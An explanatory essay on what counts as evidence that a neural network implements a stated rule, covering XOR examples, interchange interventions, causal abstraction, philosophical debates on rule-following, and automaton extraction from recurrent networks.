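# What counts as evidence that a neural network implements a stated rule

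## What it means for a network to implement a stated rule

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of small arithmetic steps. Such networks recognise images, translate text and run chatbots. No programmer writes these steps. Developers design the training process, and the network acquires its abilities during training, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). People who want to know what a finished network computes therefore have to study it much as they would any other object they did not build.

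A stated rule is an explicit function or procedure, written down in advance, that someone claims a network implements. For example, someone might claim that a network adds two numbers or checks whether brackets balance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal workings, make such claims all the time. The same claim can mean quite different things, and evidence that settles one reading may leave another open.

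### Inside a network

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form the input vector to the next. A layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the input vector, W the weights, b the biases and σ the nonlinear function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a stack of layers of this type is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

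Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error of its outputs on examples. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a method that changes each weight w in proportion to −∂error/∂w, the direction that lowers the error on the current batch. In ordinary training, this error depends only on the outputs, so two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways have the same error. The chapter also notes that a single hidden layer, if it is wide enough, can approximate any function from discrete inputs to discrete outputs. A wide network could therefore match a rule's outputs on a finite task by storing the answers one by one.

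Most language models are transformers, whose arithmetic Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds to this stream twice. First, attention heads move information between positions: for each position, a head works out how much weight to give the others and adds a weighted mix of what it reads there. Then an MLP transforms each position on its own and adds its result. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

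h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. The stream at any layer therefore equals the vector for the input plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. A researcher can take out or replace one of those contributions and watch what happens to the output.

### The same function by different procedures

A rule can be a function or a procedure. As a function, it fixes which output goes with which input and nothing more. As a procedure, it also fixes the steps in between. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) puts this in terms of states: a description of a system's function links an input state to an output state, while a description of its program adds the mediating states and the transitions between them. (The neuroscientist David Marr called these the computational and algorithmic levels.)

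The operation XOR, or "exclusive or", is small enough to show the difference completely. It takes two bits, A and B, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are three ways to compute it:

- **Lookup table.** Find the row that matches the input and read off the stored answer.
- **OR/AND procedure.** Compute "A or B" and "A and B", then return 1 if the former is true and the latter false.
- **Two-case procedure.** Compute "A and not B" and "B and not A", then return 1 if either is true.

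| A | B | Output of all three | Lookup: matching row | OR/AND: "A or B" | OR/AND: "A and B" | Two-case: "A and not B" | Two-case: "B and not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three procedures all have different intermediate columns but the same output column, so nobody could tell them apart by feeding in bits and reading the answers.

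XOR also requires a network to have intermediate values. A single unit that outputs 1 when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise, cannot compute XOR. It would need weights u and v with u > θ and v > θ (one input on), u + v ≤ θ (both on) and 0 ≤ θ (both off). But if u and v each exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ because θ ≥ 0, and this contradicts u + v ≤ θ. A network of such units therefore needs at least one hidden unit to compute XOR, and one can then ask what that unit computes.

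### Three standards for an explanation

An explanation meets the **behavioural standard** if it gives the same outputs as the network on a specified set of inputs. For XOR on bits, four runs cover every possible input, but such complete coverage is unusual. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 18 quintillion pairs, so a claim that a network adds them will rest on a sample. A behavioural match supports predictions of outputs on the inputs tested, and any further claim requires an assumption about the untested inputs. Even a complete test, as with XOR, cannot rule out any of the three procedures.

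The **algorithmic standard** also requires that the explanation's intermediate steps correspond to internal states of the network, and that the two respond alike to interventions, which overwrite an internal value during a run. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires that the stages of an explanation match the model's layers and that one can locate them. Anyone claiming that a network meets the algorithmic standard must therefore supply an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm. For the OR/AND procedure, the map might include "hidden unit 2 is on exactly when A and B are both 1".

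A matching activation is not enough for a network to implement a stated rule. Suppose a network follows the two-case procedure and also has a spare hidden unit that turns on only when both bits are 1. The unit tracks "A and B" perfectly, but its connection to the output has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output. Overwriting the unit would reveal this, because the output would not change.

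The standard way to overwrite is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. Each procedure implies a definite result:

| Base input | Source input | Lookup: copy the row | OR/AND: copy "A and B" | Two-case: copy "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
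| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first line under the OR/AND procedure, "A or B" and "A and B" are both 1 on the base input. Copying "A and B" from the source changes it to 0, so the final step returns 1, although the network would output 0 on the base or the source alone. Each procedure gives a different pair of answers across the two experiments. These answers are predictions about the network in states that ordinary inputs may never produce, and the behavioural standard does not cover them.

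*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues that an algorithm usually cannot be inferred from behaviour alone or from internal activity alone. It calls the algorithmic level the least constrained of Marr's levels, because many physical systems can realise the same algorithm.

The **mechanistic standard** requires identifying which components of the network carry out each step and how their weights do so. Here are two complete networks of threshold units, one for each procedure that uses logic gates.

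| | Hidden unit 1 is on if | Hidden unit 2 is on if | Output is 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR/AND network | A + B > 0.5 | A + B > 1.5 | unit 1 − unit 2 > 0.5 |
| Two-case network | A − B > 0.5 | B − A > 0.5 | unit 1 + unit 2 > 0.5 |

Someone who knows the weights can predict the effect of damaging or editing a network in a particular way. Removing the connection from hidden unit 2 to the output turns the OR/AND network into a plain OR, which is wrong only on (1, 1). The same damage makes the two-case network lose one of its cases, so it is wrong only on (0, 1). If the two-case network is left intact except that the weight from B to hidden unit 1 changes from −1 to 0, that unit comes on whenever A does, and the network also computes OR.

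These predictions could not have come from the algorithmic standard alone, because several mechanisms can implement the same algorithm. If the OR/AND network is given a second copy of hidden unit 2, with the same connections, its outputs on bits don't change. If the alignment map treats the two copies as a single variable, "A and B", every interchange intervention on that variable also gives the same result as before. But cutting one copy's connection to the output now does no harm, because the other copy still blocks the wrong answer. Someone who had found only one copy would have a true but incomplete account of the mechanism and would wrongly predict the effect of cutting its connection. Barez and colleagues list this kind of incompleteness among the main limits of work on real models, where an analysis can find one genuine causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

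A network can also match only part of a procedure. *Learning Internal Representations*, an early text on training hidden units, shows an XOR network with one hidden unit, which the output unit treats as a third input alongside A and B. With one set of weights that works, the hidden unit detects "A and B", and the output unit turns on if A + B − 2 × (hidden unit) > 0.5. No hidden unit represents "A or B", so the OR/AND procedure gives the right outputs, but only one of its two steps matches the network. "Count the ones, and subtract two if both are on" would be a better description.

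Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide a mechanistic explanation along these lines into *what* algorithm the network runs and *where* in the network it runs. They trained small networks on XOR and other logic gates, and found that many incompatible answers to both questions could pass the field's usual tests. The three standards therefore describe what an explanation has to get right, but they don't settle whether a given test can establish that it does.

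### Scope, tolerance and level of detail

The claim "this network computes XOR" can be checked only once it specifies which inputs it covers (exact bits, or also noisy ones) and how close to 1 an output must be to count as 1. Méloux and colleagues trained on bits with random noise added, and stopped once the average squared error for a single gate fell below 0.001. Their networks computed XOR in the sense defined by that noise and that error threshold.

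The choice of test inputs can matter more than the pass mark. If the stated rule is XOR, a network that computes OR is wrong only on (1, 1). It scores 75% when all four inputs are tested equally often, but 99% when (1, 1) makes up one test in a hundred.

To measure how faithful an explanation is to a network, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, require the analyst to specify how to compare a state of the algorithm with a state of the network, how often each intervention occurs in the test, and how to combine the individual scores into one figure. A common figure of this type is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. An IIA of 95% applies only to the set of base and source inputs used in the test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026)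 argues that because words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" stand for different quantities in different papers, a claim should name the exact quantity that its method estimates.

The level of detail is a separate choice, and a coarser explanation can still be true. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. The full description has a variable for every comparison and every value carried along. A coarser description keeps only the state of the list after each pass, and a still coarser one keeps only the unsorted input and the sorted output. Geiger and colleagues call such simplifications "lossy", though what each one keeps is accurate. Some questions can no longer be answered from them. Without the comparisons, for example, one cannot work out what would follow from reversing a single comparison.

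The claim that two networks run the same algorithm therefore also needs a stated level of detail. The OR/AND network with one AND unit and the network with two run the same algorithm if the two copies count as one variable, but different algorithms if each unit counts separately. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that definitions of "same algorithm" that ignore the level of abstraction lead to pathological results.

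### Inputs that nobody has tested

When two explanations agree on every output so far, it still matters in practice which is right, because they may disagree on the next input. The two XOR networks above agree on all four pairs of bits. Now suppose the inputs are noisy measurements, and the intended rule is to round each to the nearest bit and then apply XOR. On (0.7, 0.7) the rule gives 0. The two-case network also gives 0, but the OR/AND network gives 1, because the sum of 1.4 is below its AND unit's threshold. On (0.6, 0.4) the rule gives 1. The OR/AND network also gives 1, but the two-case network gives 0. No test on exact bits could have revealed either failure, but you can work out both from the thresholds.

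*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares transformers with simplified versions of their internal representations, on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code. The simplified versions could match the originals closely on familiar data but behave differently on systematically different inputs. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs, and sometimes only the simplified version did.

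Knowing a network's mechanism can also show researchers where to look for failures. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a small model that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Its circuit (the subset of components that produces the behaviour) represents depth as a feature's average activation over the text so far. A longer input can dilute that average, and the researchers used this to construct one that the model gets wrong. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network includes using knowledge of its mechanisms in this way to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

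Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea mainly on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price lay between two bounds. The researchers used an algorithm that earlier work had matched to the model's internal states. For each new question, they copied the relevant internal value from the model's run on that question into its runs on questions it had already answered correctly, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm required. If it did, they predicted that the model's answer to the new question was right.

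They scored predictions of whether the model's answer was correct by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On familiar price questions, their method scored 0.907, and a baseline that used the model's confidence in its first few output tokens scored 0.793. When they changed the currency format, their method's score fell to 0.856 and the baseline's to 0.631. Checking the internal steps gave the best predictions in eight of ten such shifts across five tasks.

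The method depends on having a good algorithm to check. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mixes subjects from law to algebra, it did no better than the confidence score on questions in their usual format. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because the questions share little beyond their multiple-choice form, so their algorithm for the exam was very incomplete.

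## Philosophical arguments about fitting a rule and following it

### Fitting and guiding

Philosophers and linguists argued about whether speakers follow the rules of grammar or only match them long before anyone asked the same question about neural networks. Speakers of English can produce and recognise endlessly many sentences, and a linguist can write down rules that pick out the same sentences. But those rules may have nothing to do with how speakers produce or recognise sentences.

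Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammar books. One book follows the Latin grammarians and the other is a streamlined modern system, but both sets of rules pick out exactly the same infinite set of sentences. The boys all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* every boy's behaviour, because both describe it truly. Each system *guides* only the boys who learned it, because guiding is a matter of cause and effect. For Quine, a rule guides a person only if the person knows the rule and can state it, so neither system guides native speakers who never studied grammar, even though both fit their behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives a similar example of a cyclist whose movements round a corner fit a complicated set of equations that she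 has no need to know.

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers follow rules they cannot state, which is something between merely fitting a rule and consciously following one. Quine did not dismiss this, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. Suppose two grammars both accept the string ABC, but one groups it as AB + C and the other as A + BC. Speakers' acceptance of ABC cannot decide between them. Quine argued that asking speakers which grouping is real doesn't help either, because nobody has yet explained what the question means. Any difference must show up in some further disposition, such as a readiness to accept some transformations of a sentence but not others. For example, English speakers turn "she kicked the ball" into "the ball is what she kicked", which treats "the ball" as a unit, but they have no similar way of moving "kicked the".

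In *Rules and Representations* (1980) and elsewhere, Chomsky replied that linguistics needs no special test of whether a rule is psychologically real. Physicists infer the reactions inside the sun from the light that reaches the earth, and they accept the theory that best explains the evidence. Linguists can do the same with any relevant evidence, including how children learn language and how other languages work. On this view, two grammars that generate the same sentences are rival theories about speakers.

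King says in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers think Chomsky's reply succeeds, but King does not. King prefers Michael Devitt's view that a grammar describes a language and need not describe anything in speakers' minds. Slezak (2007) sides with Chomsky in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’* and argues that Devitt fails to appreciate the special status of Chomsky's computational formalisms.

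Most claims that a network implements a rule fall into the disputed middle ground, since a network can add numbers without being able to state how. But researchers can record and overwrite any value inside a network, which gives them a kind of evidence that Quine and Chomsky lacked. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares this to a science of the mind with unlimited access to the brain. Many philosophers have argued that such a science would still have most of its explaining left to do.

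Saul Kripke raised a more radical problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All her answers so far fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives x + y if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke argued that nothing in her past answers or mental history makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57 and 5 a mistake. Her dispositions don't either, he argued, because they cover only finitely many numbers and include dispositions to make mistakes. For a network, part of the problem disappears, because anyone can enter 68 and 57 and see the output. But if the output is 5, nothing in the weights determines whether the network has added wrongly or "quadded" correctly. That depends on which rule someone has claimed it implements, so the claim has to state the rule in advance.

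### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans's "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) offered a way to meet Quine's demand for evidence. It describes a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

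One can state what all these sentences mean in several ways. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) sets out three theories from the debate that followed. The list theory has a separate axiom for each sentence. The 21-axiom theory has one axiom for each name, one for each predicate and one principle for combining them. The 20-axiom theory drops the separate principle and builds it into each of the ten predicate axioms. All three assign the same meanings to the same 100 sentences, but they differ in what should happen when a speaker's abilities change:

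| Theory | Learning one new name | Losing the axiom for one item | Changing how names and predicates combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Ten new axioms, one per sentence | One sentence lost | 100 axioms to revise |
| 21 axioms | One new axiom, ten new sentences | Ten sentences lost | One axiom to revise |
| 20 axioms | One new axiom, ten new sentences | Ten sentences lost | Ten axioms to revise |

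Suppose a learner has met only the 19 sentences that contain "a" or "F", which between them use every name and every predicate. A learner who has worked out what each word contributes will understand the other 81 sentences at first hearing, while one who has stored whole sentences will understand none of them. The pattern of loss after an injury gives similar evidence. If someone stops understanding "Fa" and the other nine sentences containing "a", but still understands the rest, the ten abilities probably had something in common. Losing isolated sentences instead would suggest that they were stored separately.

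Evans therefore proposed that tacit knowledge of a theory consists of a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. Martin Davies developed the causal side of this proposal in 1987. If a theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of ten sentences, the speaker should have one state that helps cause their understanding of all ten. Philosophers call this the mirror constraint because the theory's structure has to mirror the structure of the causes.

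Davies also saw that patterns of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who stores 100 sentence meanings separately, in a memory laid out as a ten-by-ten grid. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. When the supply of one fails, the speaker loses the same memories as if an axiom for a name or a predicate had been lost, although the speaker has no such axioms. The nutrients affect whether a memory survives regardless of its content.

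Davies's remedy was to look also at how the speaker's understanding is revised. Suppose the speaker learns from one sentence that "a" now refers to Tom. If one state supplies the meaning of "a" everywhere, the speaker's understanding of the other nine sentences should change too. In the grid, correcting one cell doesn't change the others. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that a cleverer nutrient story might also get the pattern of revision right, and suggests that Davies may have no general answer.

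The same difficulty affects ablation, the removal of a component from a network. If removing a component makes the network fail on all ten sentences about John, the component may carry the meaning of "a". Or it may do something that ten separately stored answers all depend on. The damage looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to change what the component represents and see whether all ten answers change accordingly.

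Crispin Wright objected that even a perfect match between theory and causes might show only that a speaker responds to the form of words, and nothing about their meaning. Alexander Miller defends the mirror constraint against Wright in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), and argues that Wright's own alternative presupposes it. Evans did not think that speakers *believe* the axioms. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can use the belief in countless ways, for instance to protect her family or harm an enemy, whereas a rat that has learned to avoid the substance can only avoid it. A speaker's grasp of an axiom is more like the rat's state, because it serves only to produce and understand sentences. According to the blog post, this means that the speaker's grasp isn't knowledge at all.

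A claim that a network implements a rule need not use the word "knowledge", but it does need something like Davies's condition of causal systematicity, which requires a common pattern in the outputs to have a common internal cause. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions for tacit knowledge. Céline Budding argues that features of large language models' architecture allow them to meet all three (semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity). If she is right, such a model could have tacit knowledge of a rule, but experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular model has tacit knowledge of a particular rule.

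### Levels of description and standards of evidence

Cognitive scientists drew similar distinctions for computation in general. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr explained his three levels with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, and addition suits the job partly because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which items are rung up. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the wheels or transistors that carry out those steps.

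Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) distinguishes two ways in which a model can be equivalent to the system it describes. They are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. He recommended timing as one test of strong equivalence. A person who works out 45 + 38 by counting up from 45 needs 38 steps, while a person who adds the columns needs two additions and a carry. If the second number grows, the first person slows down much more. Timing works less well for networks, because a standard transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, however hard the sum. The time it takes to produce one token therefore reveals very little about its procedure, and researchers have to look for the steps inside the network.

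Christopher Peacocke argued in 1986 for a level of description between Marr's first two, which he called level 1.5. A description at this level specifies what information a system draws on to compute a function, but leaves open the algorithm that uses it. In Evans's language, one speaker might look up the name before the predicate and another the predicate before the name, so that they follow different algorithms but draw on the same information about words. A speaker who relies on the list draws on different information, 100 facts about whole sentences. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* makes a related point about theories of competence, which describe what a person or machine must master to perform a task. Such a theory can specify far more than a function and still cover a whole class of algorithms, and a psychologist may be interested in the properties those algorithms share.

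Levels of description are easy to confuse with standards of evidence, but the two don't always match. A level specifies what a claim is about, and a standard specifies what someone has to establish before the claim deserves acceptance. Someone might say that a network follows the OR/AND procedure for XOR and offer its four correct outputs as proof. The claim is at Marr's algorithmic level, but the evidence meets only the behavioural standard. Conversely, evidence about the mechanism can support a claim about the function. For example, one can sometimes use the weights of a small network to prove what it will output for every number in a range, including numbers that nobody has tried.

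Evans's tests can provide good evidence that a speaker draws on information about single words, which is a claim at level 1.5. But however many sentences one tests, the results are no evidence about whether the speaker looks up the name or the predicate first.

### Whether a rock can compute

All these distinctions assume that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. Hilary Putnam challenged this in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a simple machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four moments, a rock also goes through four physical states, p1 to p4, which are all different because its atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement. If we define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any finite sequence of states, so it seems that every rock runs every such program.

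In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle similarly suggested that the wall behind his back was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. If sharing a program's structure is enough to implement it, then claims of implementation are true but worthless.

The obvious weakness of Putnam's mapping is that he constructs it after the event, from one history. A machine that implements a program would also have done the right thing if its state had been different. David Chalmers pressed this objection in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), but found it insufficient by itself. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings could still satisfy the conditions about what would have happened in other states, for any machine that has no inputs. He thought the problem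 was that Putnam treated each state of the machine as having no internal structure.

Chalmers therefore described computations as combinatorial state automata, whose states are lists of separate components. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. The OR/AND procedure has five components: the two inputs, "A or B", "A and B" and the output. Each is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states. The system has to move to the correct next state from every one, including states that ordinary inputs never produce, such as "A and B" being 1 while "A or B" is 0. The rock fails because it has passed through only a few states and has no parts that play these roles.

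Chalmers's conditions concern what would happen if someone changed one part and left the others alone, and interventions on a network can test conditions of this kind directly. His reply has not settled the triviality argument, since Geiger, Harding and Icard point to a 2025 theorem that revives it for neural networks if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

### Does an explanation need a mechanism?

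Even if the mapping is reasonable and the algorithm does describe what the system does, philosophers of science disagree about whether the algorithm explains the system's behaviour. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model in neuroscience explains something only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism responsible, and if the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

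One of their targets was a well-known model of finger movements. People can wag their two index fingers in step or in alternation, but if they start in alternation and speed up, they suddenly fall into step. The model describes this with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Alternation (φ = π) is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4. If b/a falls as the fingers speed up, the equation predicts a sudden switch when the ratio reaches 1/4. This fits the behaviour well, but a and b do not stand for any identified part of the brain or muscles, so Kaplan and Craver hold that the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

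Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi make a similar demand for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the model itself, and not about a larger system that also includes tools or special prompts.
- It is ontic, which means that the things it mentions really exist in the network and are more than useful fictions.
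- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows a continuous chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable.

The causal condition excludes mere correlations, like the one between temperature and ice cream sales. It also excludes explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is there to pump blood."

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define "explanatory faithfulness" as the degree to which the intermediate values an explanation gives for each layer match the network's activations on a set of inputs. Without the causal condition, such a match would be too weak. In the earlier example of the two-case XOR network with a spare hidden unit that doesn't affect the output, that unit's activation equals "A and B" on every input, and the sum of all three hidden activations equals "A or B". A suitable alignment map can therefore match both steps of the OR/AND procedure to values in the hidden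 layer. Only the causal condition rules out this explanation, because the network gets its answer in another way.

The opposing view is that an explanation can leave out the mechanism and still be complete for its purpose. Putnam defended this view in 1975 with the example of a square peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, that will not go through a one-inch round hole in a board. The peg's diagonal is about 1.33 inches, and the peg and the board are both rigid. Putnam thought these facts explained the failure better than a description of every atom in the peg would, because the geometry would be lost among irrelevant details.

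When the goal is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time, Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to imagine what more one could ask for than an algorithm that captures its causes at a coarser level. But they think people almost never want only this, and usually want to know what the network will do on inputs they haven't seen or after further training.

One way to test the two views is to pick a question and check whether the answer is the same for every mechanism that fits the coarse explanation. The peg won't go through the hole whether it is made of pine or steel, so the geometry is enough to answer that question. The effect of a hammer blow, however, depends on the material. Similarly, if a network handles Evans's language according to the 21-axiom theory, the theory fully explains why it understands a new sentence made of familiar words, because any network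 that works that way would understand the sentence. But which sentences the network loses when a particular unit fails depends on the mechanism, as with damage to the XOR networks. If someone retrains the network on "Fa" until it means that Tom is bald, the network might change its entry for "a", or it might store an exception for that one sentence. The 21-axiom theory doesn't determine which will happen, because it only describes the network before the retraining.

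By this test, demanding the full mechanism in every explanation goes too far, but Kaplan and Craver allow a model to simplify and leave things out. An algorithm can meet their requirement at its own level of detail if it comes with an alignment map and passes the right interventions, but not if it merely gives the right outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly accept that the right degree of precision depends on the purpose, since someone who must guarantee that a model is safe may need a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it.

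What may count as a part is still in dispute. In trained networks, a variable often corresponds to a pattern spread across many units. Counting only single units as parts would rule out many good explanations of networks, but counting any pattern, however contrived, would make implementation nearly as easy to achieve as in Putnam's argument that a rock implements every finite automaton. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a very permissive notion of implementation, but they expect a good explanation to help predict behaviour in new cases. In their example, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to judge whether the two pairs match, meaning that the items are the same in both pairs or different in both. A natural hypothesis is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. If so, and if the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the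 method should also work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent "same" represented, at best, something narrower, such as "same expression".

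## Behavioural tests and surrogate models

The simplest way to check whether a network implements a stated rule is to compare its outputs with the rule's. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it works even for a model that a researcher can reach only through a company's website.

### Choosing the test inputs

Testing a network on random inputs can give evidence that its error rate is low. If the network is wrong on a fraction p of such inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0015 and n = 2,000, this is about 5%, so passing all 2,000 tests is good evidence that the error rate is below 0.15%. This only applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

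A low error rate can also be very weak evidence that a model implements the rule. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

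A better test uses inputs on which rival rules disagree. Suppose a network accepts "(())" and rejects "(()". It might require every bracket to have a proper partner, or it might only compare the number of opening and closing brackets. Testing thousands more strings like these would not show which rule it follows, because both rules give the same answers on them. The rules disagree on ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but no proper pair.

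If a machine with finitely many states can follow a rule, the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two different states of the smallest such machine, some continuation is valid from one but not from the other. That continuation can be hard to find. Vafa and colleagues give two Connect Four positions that a sequence of four moves can separate, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

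If the input space is small, researchers can test every input. This establishes which function the network computes on those inputs but, as with the three XOR procedures, not how the network computes it.

### Extracting an automaton

When there are infinitely many possible inputs, a program can search for informative ones to test. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this for recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a vector, the hidden state, after each symbol. They wanted to describe each network as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and symbol, and a list of the states in which it accepts the string.

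Their method uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts the same strings as the network and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree.

Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that never have two 0s in a row. L* could learn this as follows:

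1. It asks about the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts all three, so L* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "00".
3. L* infers that the empty string and "0" must lead to different states, because adding a 0 is harmless after one and fatal after the other. From now on it also tests each string with an extra 0 at the end.
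4. It asks more membership queries and treats strings with the same pattern of answers as leading to the same state.

| String so far | Does the network accept it? | Does it accept the string plus "0"? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, 1, 01 | yes | yes | no 0 just before |
| 0 | yes | no | one 0 just before |
| 00, 000, 001 | no | no | already failed |

L* now proposes an automaton with these three states, which is correct.

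A membership query is easy to answer by running the network. An equivalence query is much harder because it covers infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues answered it approximately by building a second automaton from the network's hidden states. They divided the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and treated each region as a state. When the two automata classified a string differently, they ran the network on it to see which was wrong. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. If the second automaton was wrong, they divided a region further. The search ended when the two automata agreed, though the network could still differ from both.

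The method took under two seconds to recover the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple test languages. In 36 of 54 further experiments on randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on.

The L*-based method also found mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Another network correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings of letters and brackets. Each of the first counterexamples led L* to handle brackets nested one level deeper, until the search reached an unbalanced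 string that the network accepted.

A successful extraction still meets only the behavioural standard. L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers it has received, however the network computes them. In the bracket experiment, the automaton needed new states for each level of nesting. L* would produce the same automaton whether the network had a separate pattern of activations for each level or kept a single running count.

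Some networks do not match any small automaton. For the email network, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

### Other surrogates

An extracted automaton is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to a network's outputs. Another common surrogate is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether A equals 1, and gives an answer at the end of each branch. A tree can reproduce XOR by testing A and then B, although a network may process both at once.

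LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a surrogate around a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network f on each copy z, and fits a simple model g by minimising

Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity,

where the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of g then estimate how much each part of the input matters locally.

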